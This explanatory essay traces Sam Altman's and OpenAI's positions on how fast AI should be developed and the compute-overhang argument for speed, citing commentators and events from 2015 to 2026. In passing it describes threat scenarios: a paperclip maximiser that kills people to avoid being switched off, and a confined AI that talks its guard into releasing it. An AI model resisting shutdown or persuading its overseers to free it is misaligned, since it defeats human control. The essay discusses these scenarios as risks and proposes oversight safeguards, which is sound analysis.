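# Sam Altman, the pace of AI development, and the claim that speed serves safety

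## What is the dispute over the pace of AI, and who takes part in it?

The dispute over the pace of AI is about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence that could match, and later exceed, human abilities. As with any new technology, some people want the benefits soon and others want rules first. This dispute is unusual because several AI developers claim that the technology could be catastrophic, but that building it quickly is the safer course.

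The best-known person to make that claim is Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Io Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* (2024), calls its founding ambition paradoxical: OpenAI would make sure that very powerful AI benefited all of humanity by being the first to build it. In 2019, OpenAI added a for-profit arm to attract investors and help cover the cost of training large models. Former OpenAI employees founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Both are frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time.

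### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For example, the same system could audit a company's accounts and plan a chemistry experiment, without anybody having built it for either job. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Definitions of AGI differ, even within one company. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Hendrix's *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's February 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, defines it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Such a system would not meet the charter's definition if it needed a person to direct every step. In Scientific American's *In the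 Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik dismisses AGI as little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that such a contested idea makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. So people who disagree about whether AGI is near may be using different definitions.

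Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'* (2023) gives the standard example of failure, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser. This machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their atoms could be used to make more paperclips.

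Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Installing more AI chips adds compute even if nobody has a new idea about what to run on them.

Timelines are estimates of how long AGI will take, and they vary widely. Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, between Altman's dismissal and return. In Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023), he gave a 90% confidence interval of four to forty years. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two forecasters review each other's evidence and still differ by a factor of two or three on how long the main milestones will take.

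Takeoff is the period from the first AGI to far more powerful systems. It would be fast if a superintelligence appeared about two months after the first AGI, and slow if that took ten years.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make a takeoff fast. For example, a model writes better training software, which is used to train a better model, which then improves the software again. The researcher Carl Shulman gave figures relevant to this loop in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. He said that over a period in which computing performance rose about a million-fold, the labour and investment behind the gains had to grow 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of performance for a little over four doublings of labour and investment. If AI does the research, and twice the computing performance means twice the researchers,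 the supply of researchers doubles more than four times for every doubling that further progress requires, so progress accelerates.

The argument depends mostly on that second supposition. Research may run short of experiments, data or factories before it runs short of researchers. In *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, an interview with Segan, Shear describes people who expect each gain in intelligence to be harder than the last, and the added intelligence not to be enough to make up for it. He replies that nobody knows, because nobody has tried. Much of the argument about pace depends on this unknown, since a fast takeoff would leave developers little time to notice and correct a mistake.

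### The camps

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI to progress as fast as possible. The name is a pun on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has heavily funded research on AI risk. A pseudonymous blogger, "Beff Jezos", began outlining the philosophy in 2022; *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer. Verdon started from a contested theory in physics, that the universe favours forms of matter which use up energy quickly, and concluded that humanity's purpose is to consume more energy and to create ever more powerful intelligence to that end. Not every supporter shares this view of the universe. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that the idea is simply that more progress cures the problems progress causes. The movement also drew in technologists who do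 not work on AI, which The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* attributes to their worry that public suspicion of the whole industry had become entrenched.

On October 16, 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the most widely read text to express this mood. Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he reasons, so only technology can sustain growth. He calls AI the most general technology of all, a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder". Andreessen explicitly endorses "accelerationism" and puts Beff Jezos first in a list of "patron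 saints".

Andreessen's argument does not account for his opponents' main concern, that AI might kill people on a large scale. If it might, the lives lost to delay have to be weighed against the lives delay would save, and he doesn't estimate how many it would save. He lists "existential risk" as one of the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign", alongside "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", and he answers the fear of losing control by declaring that people "will always be the masters of technology".

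Accelerationists use the name "doomers" for people who fear an AI catastrophe and want to slow or stop development. The most prominent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has called for a worldwide ban on advanced development. In a passage of that call quoted in Not Boring's *Narrative Tug of War*, governments would track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Shear recalls that in 2001 Yudkowsky was urging people on a futurist mailing list to build a machine god, and only later decided that it would probably kill everyone. Others in this camp ask for much less than a ban, and many work on alignment research.

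Company leaders such as Altman accept much of this diagnosis but continue to build AI. In its February 2023 statement, OpenAI said that some people in the field consider the dangers of AGI fictitious, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". It also wrote that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable, because the benefits would be so great. OpenAI's later *AI progress and recommendations* still describes the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic", and raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement.

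The blogger Scott Alexander found this position hard to believe. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared OpenAI to an oil company that regrets nothing, plans to keep pumping, and promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future. He suggested that even an honest company in that position might wait for a final proof of danger that never comes. OpenAI had said it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance of benefits and harms from releasing its models shifted, but it did not say how it would measure that shift, so Alexander's worry remains unanswered.

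A last group of critics thinks that everyone above is arguing about the wrong thing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticise, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these share a hope of using technology or disciplined reasoning to surpass present human limits, and a concern with the very distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's paper, which traces the wish to build AGI through these schools to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse both make AGI seem the most important thing in the world, and draw attention away from the harm AI already does to workers,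 marginalised groups and the environment. Talk of "safety", they add, lets companies pose as guardians of humanity while they sell unsafe products and gather power. Gebru's example, in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, is Anthropic, which she says received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

The paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a defined job, but not one that is supposed to do everything, because no list of tests would cover its uses. Readers can accept this argument even if they reject the genealogy, and many do reject it. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs is informative.

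The charge that concern about extinction distracts from present harms is also open to dispute. Andrew Critch and Dan Hendrycks, two researchers who take extinction seriously, told Dodds that fair solutions to today's problems are a necessary step towards handling later ones. The charge is stronger against people who use future risks as a reason to put off dealing with present harms. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in January 2024, wanted the debate to turn to whom AI systems include and exclude. The University of Edinburgh article is blunter, describing AGI as nowhere near and existential risk as "largely a bugbear". That forecast dates from November 2023, but the case for dealing with present harms does not depend on it.

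By 2026, a more popular form of opposition had also emerged. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that June, Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to concentrate power and have protested and voted against data centres.

### Shear's grid, and Altman's place on it

Shear proposed a grid based on two questions: how much AI will change the world, and whether development should speed up or slow down. He offered it as an alternative to the split between accelerationists and safety advocates, to which news reports often reduce the dispute.

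| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| **World-changing impact** | The original e/acc | Yudkowsky and effective altruists who fear extinction |
| **Moderate impact** | Techno-optimists such as Andreessen | Critics of big tech who want regulation |

People in the same column can have almost nothing else in common. In Shear's reading, Andreessen wants speed because he thinks AI is a technology like others, though Andreessen also writes of an "intelligence takeoff". The first e/acc supporters wanted speed because they thought it would produce a successor to humanity, an outcome they mostly accepted. On the other side, a campaigner who would regulate AI as she would regulate Facebook may regard Yudkowsky's fears as science fiction. Proof that AI was about to surpass humans might make a techno-optimist cautious, but an original e/acc supporter would already have expected it.

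The groups in the top row also have more in common than their quarrels suggest. Shear told Segan that e/acc and effective altruism agree about nearly everything except whether the end of humanity would be bad. Torres also sees them as closely related, but describes their disagreement differently. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Torres finds their visions of the future "more or less identical". In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says they differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Shear's account describes the founders of e/acc better, while Torres's leaves more room for people who want both speed and survival.

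Altman is hard to place on the grid. Shear does not place him in the interview, and Dodds calls his position "a matter of speculation", noting that he toured the world warning politicians of existential danger while commercialising OpenAI's products and publicly flirting with Verdon's ideas. "Accelerationist" is mostly a label that others give him. On the first question, OpenAI's statements clearly put him in the top row, alongside Yudkowsky. But he differs from Yudkowsky on the second, wanting to build quickly now and slow down later, at what OpenAI calls "critical junctures". Shear holds a similar view. He told Mercury that the time to pause is close to human-level intelligence and that 2023 was too early. The grid has no place for that answer because it leaves out timing. In 2026 Altman and his rivals did call for slower development.

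OpenAI's 2023 statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, has the clearest explanation of how someone who sees extreme danger in AI can still favor speed. It sorts possible futures by how soon AGI arrives (timelines) and how quickly AI advances from there (takeoff), and it says many at the company think short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination. Altman and other company leaders have defended speed as a route to safety with three arguments. The first is that if AGI comes soon, before a large stock of unused compute has built up, the takeoff will be slower and society will have longer to adapt. The second is that developers learn how to make AI safe by building capable models and releasing them step by step, while mistakes are still small. The third is that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it is better for careful companies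 to be in the lead.

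## What did Sam Altman say about pace between 2015 and 2025?

In early 2015, before he had a company that built AI, Altman published two essays about its danger on his blog. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than evil, and that it might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without malice.

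Altman was unsure how fast AI would progress. He wrote that computers and programs were improving exponentially and that self-improving software would too, so progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". He thought it might also be so gradual that people barely noticed. He declined to choose between ten years and a hundred, though in the second essay he guessed that superhuman AI was "probably still decades away".

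In the second essay, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked all governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He thought the United States would need a new agency because the technology industry had stopped trusting the government. The agency would look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training a very powerful system or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show the agency what their systems could do, without having to explain how those systems worked.

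Beyond some checkpoint, the agency would also require safeguards against accidents. Developers might have to work only on computers disconnected from all networks and let outsiders review parts of their code. Self-improving software would need a person to intervene before each new round of improvement. This last rule would slow recursive self-improvement, because the software could improve only as fast as a person could review each round.

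Altman thought these safeguards would work only against accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. He pointed to thought experiments in which a confined AI persuades its guard to release it. He also wanted the first superhuman system to follow built-in rules: do no harm to humanity, detect rival systems without acting against them, and otherwise leave the world alone. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement this.

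Altman did not call for slower development overall in either essay. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", with "minimal drag on innovation". He dismissed the worry that rules would let another country develop the technology first, arguing that American companies had such a large head start. He thanked Dario Amodei first, and with special emphasis, for comments. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive.

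He could be flippant about the same danger. At a conference that June, he said AI would probably destroy the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, also reports him saying that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. By then he had suggested to Musk that someone other than Google should build the technology first, and OpenAI was founded in December.

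### From ChatGPT to the Senate, 2022 and 2023

Altman's most quoted remark on speed is a joke. In *The Automation Race*, a *New York Times* column on effective accelerationism (e/acc), Roose reports that Altman replied to a post by Beff Jezos with "you cannot out-accelerate me". The Free Press, which dates the remark to 2022, calls Altman the movement's "poster boy" but adds that he does not describe himself as e/acc. The remark is good evidence that he enjoyed the company of accelerationists online, but we can infer little from it about his views on policy.

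In a January 2023 interview with the technology journalist Connie Loizos, Altman said the good case was so good that describing it made a person sound crazy, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us" (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). In the short term, he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI that decided to be evil.

He promised Loizos that OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like". He also said that releasing it gradually, starting with weak and imperfect systems such as ChatGPT, was the most responsible course. OpenAI was doing both at the time. It had finished training GPT-4 by about September 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT, built on a model that outside developers had been able to use for about ten months.

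Altman wanted society to set broad limits on what AI systems may do and leave users free within them. He also thought competition was good "at least until we get to AGI", which leaves open what should replace it then. One commenter on the transcript doubted that OpenAI could keep waiting until society was ready, because market competition would push every company to release sooner.

The February 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, went further on rules than the interview had. OpenAI wrote that new systems should be independently audited before release, and might one day need independent review before they are trained. It wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. It also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

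Such an agreement would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose developers have been quadrupling their training compute every year and agree to no more than double it. The limit covers only hardware, so researchers can go on finding better algorithms. If those algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result each year, the agreement would reduce the combined yearly gain from eightfold to at most fourfold.

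In March 2023, Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman responded on April 13 at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) event. According to Business Insider, he said he really agreed with "parts of the thrust" and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release. He complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

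So Altman objected more to the timing of the pause than to the idea of one. He did not suggest a better time, and OpenAI had not said how anybody would recognise its "critical junctures". Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reported that he told the same audience OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, with "all sorts of safety issues" that the letter left out. A pause in training larger models would not have affected those products.

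A month later, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, written for a hearing on May 16, Altman (2023) called regulation "essential" and proposed licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Since this covered development as well as release, a company might have needed permission before it started training. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that when Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what he would do, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences.

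The request was unusual even among the companies at the hearing. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, while Altman wanted rules for the most capable models whatever their use. But he also called American leadership "critical" at the hearing, a theme he stressed more two years later.

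At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his worst nightmare. The threat in the 2015 essay was extinction, but Altman did not correct him. He replied about jobs, with considerable optimism, and advised thinking of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not answered the question. Altman then said that OpenAI had tried to be very clear about the magnitude of the risks.

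He was more direct in writing. On May 22, 2023, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which starts from the possibility that within ten years AI will exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project for them, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier "to a certain rate per year".

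Unlike February's limit on compute, a cap on capability would also cover gains from better algorithms. But it would need a measure of capability that all the companies accepted, whereas an inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter. The founders also proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and they thought that tracking compute and energy could make it workable.

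They exempted everything below a high threshold, including the systems of the day, whose risks they compared to those of other internet technologies. They also ruled out a complete stop, writing that preventing superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman's name was at the top of the list of signatories. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) notes that he had criticized the earlier pause letter for lacking nuance, and that such a short statement hardly had more. Unlike the pause letter, which would have restricted OpenAI's next model, the May statement did not commit its signatories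 to any specific action.

### Abundance and the race with China, 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 Altman wrote in an essay called *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. He acknowledged that there would be serious risks, including disruption to jobs, but his most pointed warning was about scarcity. He argued that unless the world built enough chips and energy supply, AI would become a resource that nations fought wars over and that mostly served the rich. He had discussed limiting the growth of compute in 2023, but now he wanted much more of it, and the essay did not propose a regulator.

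Altman was more confident in *Reflections*, from January 2025. He wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. He still thought gradual release was the best way to make AI safe, because it let society adapt and developers learn from experience. He called for great care and again proposed no new rules.

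Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) describes a hearing about beating China, with "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". It reports that Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI. He said that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be "disastrous" for the country's lead, though two years earlier he had recommended that the government consider licences for releasing such models.

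A month later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he announced that "the takeoff has started". Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a larval form of recursive self-improvement. In 2015 he had feared that this process would accelerate sharply, and had wanted a person to approve each step. Now he expected people to adapt to each advance and soon take it for granted. He still wanted to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also wanted society to start discussing what limits to place on its use.

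OpenAI's recommendations on AI progress, published in November 2025, brought back some of the earlier caution. The company wrote that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it. It asked frontier companies to share safety standards and research, and to work closely with governments on risks such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. For AI at roughly its present level, it wanted few new regulatory burdens and warned against a patchwork of rules in fifty states. The founders had made the same distinction between ordinary and superintelligent AI in May 2023. OpenAI no longer proposed the international inspectorate or the yearly limit on capability, but it left open whether to slow development as AI neared recursive self-improvement.

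### What stayed the same, and what changed

From 2015 to 2025, Altman held that AI could be catastrophic, that it could also do enormous good, and that nobody could or should stop it for ever. His emphasis shifted from the danger towards the benefits. In 2015 he wrote that the good outcome was "not the default case", but by 2025 he was describing a future he expected to be gentle. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a later commentary, asks what it could mean to "de-escalate the rhetoric" around AI if the technology may be the threat he described in 2015.

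His proposals changed more than his beliefs about the stakes did.

| | 2015 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected arrival** | Superhuman AI probably decades away | AI better than experts in most fields conceivable within ten years | Takeoff already under way |
| **Government permission** | A new agency, with safeguards past a checkpoint | Licences to develop and release models above a threshold | Approval before release would be "disastrous" |
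| **Limits on speed** | Human intervention in each round of self-improvement | Possible caps on growth in compute or capability | An open question whether to slow down near recursive self-improvement |
| **Foreign competition** | American lead large enough to survive some regulation | American leadership "critical" | Regulation must not slow the country down |

The first two rows show that as Altman came to think superhuman AI was closer, he asked for less government control over its release. He had originally called for that control because the technology was dangerous, so one would expect the case for regulation to have become more urgent as the technology got closer.

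One explanation is that he learned from experience. He told the MIT audience that OpenAI puts imperfect systems into the world and has to "change our minds with new data frequently". In at least one clear case, it did change its mind. OpenAI originally meant to release everything it made, but in a note to the February 2023 statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". Altman's Senate evidence also included OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. Someone who had expected each new model to be harder to control might reasonably worry less after seeing such results.

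Competition from America's rivals could also have changed his mind. In 2015 he believed that a little regulation could not make American companies lose their lead, and a smaller lead would weaken that argument. If so, he wanted safe development throughout but changed his estimate of how much regulation would threaten that lead.

The problem with this explanation is that Altman never asked for licences for systems like ChatGPT. He and his co-founders exempted them and reserved the strict regime for far more powerful models. Good results with exempt models show that the exemption was sensible, but they are much weaker evidence about the models the licences were meant for. There is also some evidence about how Altman responded to arguments. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, a critic to whom he had sent the draft reports that Altman cut and reworded sentences to accommodate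 other views, but did not change his mind on the important disagreements.

The other explanation is commercial. Marcus told the Senate, "Missions drift." He recalled that OpenAI had promised in 2015 to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said that it was now largely beholden to Microsoft, its main investor. Altman replied for the company in written evidence that Microsoft had no seat on the board, a nonprofit controlled the business, and OpenAI capped investors' profits. But a company that wants more money from its investors may still need to please them, even if they have no vote. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* adds that his plans to expand chip production conflicted with OpenAI's stated worry about a compute overhang.

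Some critics think that even the request for licences was self-interested. The technology founder Antonio García Martínez told The Free Press that big firms use AI safety as an excuse to keep out start-ups. An established company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, and a new one may not. Altman did think about competitors in this way. In an email to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the 2026 court case *Musk v. Altman*, he wrote that one measure "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". In the same sentence, he said it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, which a person worried about a race might want for reasons other than self-interest.

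The commercial explanation fits the reversal on licences better than the learning explanation. OpenAI had more to gain from a barrier to entry in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and rivals were hurrying to respond, than from a rule in 2025 that might delay its own releases. But the commercial explanation is also suspect, because if asking for regulation and opposing it both count as greed, nothing Altman said about rules could have counted against it.

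It also fits the early record poorly. Altman described AI as a mortal danger before he had an AI company to promote, and he already wanted to slow innovation as little as possible, which is part of his 2025 message. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* suggests he was consistent in a less flattering way, by fulfilling his own prophecy. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was very likely to come, and then set about building it.

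Politics explains part of the change too. In May 2023 Blumenthal opened the hearing by regretting that Congress had failed to regulate social media, and Altman proposed a regulator for AI. In May 2025 the senators wanted to hear how America would win, and Altman warned them against slowing down. The change could be opportunism, or a sensible decision not to ask for licences when they had little chance of passing. But politics does not explain why he called government approval "disastrous" when he could have said nothing about it.

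Altman changed direction in 2026 and called for slower development. By then OpenAI's agents were doing a growing share of its research, and its chief scientist argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports.

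## Would building AGI sooner make the final stage slower?

In its February 2023 statement, OpenAI said it preferred short timelines because they seemed likely to make coordination easier and to lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", according to the copy in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

A compute overhang is computing capacity that exists but that nobody yet uses for advanced AI. Suppose training the first AGI takes every chip a company can get. The company then cannot train one ten times larger until somebody builds more data centres. Now suppose researchers stay stuck for a decade while the world fills up with powerful chips bought for other purposes, and then somebody finds the missing idea. That person could train an AGI on a small fraction of the available chips and, soon afterwards, a far more powerful system on the rest. People would have little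 time to notice that the first system was misbehaving, let alone fix it.

The argument is that there is less spare compute now than there will be later, so nobody could suddenly scale up an AGI built now. Takeoff would therefore be slower, and people would have longer to correct their mistakes.

### How much compute is at stake

If compute grows fourfold a year, an AGI built three years later would have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute available.

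But people who are trying to reach AGI also buy chips. If their effort raises compute growth to fivefold a year, there will be 125 times today's compute in three years, nearly double the earlier figure of 64 times. Fivefold growth passes 64 times after two years and seven months, so hurrying reduces the overhang only if it brings AGI forward by more than about five months.

A pause in training can create an overhang too. If developers stop for a year while factories keep making chips, they can restart with four times the compute they had when they stopped. Without the pause, they would have had just as much compute by that date, but they would also have trained models of intermediate sizes along the way and seen how each behaved.

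These growth rates are realistic for now. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts that frontier companies may keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two. It projects slower growth after that, assuming that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the wait for more. Slower growth would weaken the argument for hurrying. If compute only doubled every year, companies would have twice as much when they resumed after a one-year pause.

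Some overhang would remain however early AGI arrived, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. If a company trained its first AGI on 100,000 chips and needed ten chips to run one copy, it could run 10,000 copies as soon as training ended. If those copies could do AI research, the company would immediately gain a very large research department.

### The premises that OpenAI left out

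Outsiders sympathetic to OpenAI's strategy have tried to fill in the missing steps. They concede that long timelines followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, since people would have more time before takeoff and just as much during it. But they claim that a slow takeoff becomes harder to achieve over time.

One reason is that the supply of compute might jump because of a new kind of chip, a surge in investment, or the end of a moratorium on large training runs. If AGI arrived just after such a jump, it would have a lot of room to grow.

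The other reason is coordination. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, could train the most capable models, and most of their leaders at least admitted that the technology was dangerous. With time, the promise of profit would bring in more companies, some of them Chinese and some less careful, making it harder to agree to slow down at the critical moment. The need for enormous amounts of compute also made the developers easy to identify. In a note to its statement, OpenAI counted this among the "gifts" it had not expected.

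Even if all this is right, hurrying is worthwhile only if a month gained during takeoff does more for safety than the months given up beforehand. It also has to be possible to get through a slow takeoff safely, which depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

### Objections from 2023

Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company partly because he thought that even harmless chatbots leave researchers less time to prepare for superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten, he noted that after OpenAI's advances, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031. He thought they had probably overreacted, but if they were right, researchers who had been counting on twenty years to learn how to control such a system now had eight. In his analogy, environmentalists plan to have solar power ready by 2045, but the oil company invents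 a fuel that puts every major city under water by 2031.

Alexander then tried to work out what OpenAI might be thinking, and his version of the compute argument depends more on algorithms than on chips. He supposed that people could handle an AI with an IQ of 200 but perhaps not one with an IQ of 1,000, so they should want as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the best algorithms by the time the first one appears, reaching the second requires buying much bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If good algorithms remain undiscovered, the first AI might find them and improve itself on the computers it already has. On this view, the world should do a lot of AI research now, so that no easy improvements are left for an AI to find.

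He was not persuaded by his own reconstruction of the argument. He doubted that moving faster now would provide more time later, and he pointed out that the plan works only if everyone behaves well at the end. Companies that had raced for years would have to become careful just as their products became most valuable.

Nate Soares, the critic to whom Altman had sent the draft, made a more basic objection. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. His notes in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* challenge the idea that developers can choose a slow takeoff at all, though they do not address the sentence about the overhang. He expected a sharp change at some point, for reasons that had little to do with how companies release their models. He did not expect OpenAI's plan of continuous release "to help much in slowing down or smoothing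 out a foom", which is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. If Soares is right, OpenAI could control when takeoff starts but not how long it lasts, so hurrying would leave less time before takeoff without making takeoff slower.

The argument also has a gap. An overhang is harmless until somebody uses it, and a careful company that discovered AGI in a world full of idle chips could scale its system up slowly and test it at every size. The danger comes from a company that would rush to use every chip at once. But OpenAI's plan also relies on slowing down at critical junctures, and if companies like that are still around at the end, it is hard to see why they would slow down when OpenAI wanted them to.

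### Altman's plan to build more chips

In February 2024, a year after OpenAI published its statement, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In his Obsolete article responding to the news, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Altman of undercutting OpenAI's own safety strategy.

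Lovely argued that if spare compute makes takeoff dangerous, someone worried about takeoff should not try to produce as much compute as possible. More chips would bring AGI sooner and also make takeoff faster once it began. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but he calculated that even one percent of it would nearly double what the world had spent on chip-making equipment the previous year.

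Altman's defenders reply that they expect AI to improve continuously, with no sharp jump at AGI that spare compute could fuel. They expect AI systems to be so useful, long before AGI, that companies put every new chip to work as soon as it leaves the factory, so no large stock of idle chips builds up. They also expect developers to see how models behave at each size. Altman describes progress this way in *The Gentle Singularity*, calling it "one smooth curve".

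This reply may well be right about AI, but it does not save the original argument. If progress is smooth and the market uses chips as fast as factories can make them, delay doesn't create much of an overhang either, and OpenAI loses one of its two reasons for preferring short timelines. Altman could avoid the contradiction by saying that only idle chips are dangerous. But a company with a million chips answering customers' questions could move them to AI research on the day it had an AGI, if it were willing to lose the customers.

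### What happened to the spare compute

By 2026 there was much better evidence. The fullest account of the hardware is Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026). Newman argues that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the world had a large overhang of unused potential for AI. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. Huge amounts of digital text were already available for training. He estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022.

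So the premise that there was little spare compute in 2023 was only half true. Few suitable chips were idle, and companies complained of shortages even then. But chipmakers could make far more and needed only a reason to, which ChatGPT gave them. A thousandfold increase in a little over four years is roughly fivefold a year, although Newman also says capacity now doubles every seven months, which is closer to 3.3-fold a year. Both figures can be right only if growth was faster in the early years.

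Events went against OpenAI's argument mainly because AI developers' own success drove much of the growth in compute, which the argument treats as happening in the background while developers decide how fast to go. Without ChatGPT, the same investment might have come a few years later and in a greater rush. But by making AI profitable, OpenAI helped create the demand that made the stock of chips grow so fast, rather than using up a fixed stock before it could grow.

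Altman contributed directly. He proposed his $7 trillion plan to investors in 2024, but by 2026 what mattered was his pursuit of data-centre deals. Newman cites an estimate that OpenAI has contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic.

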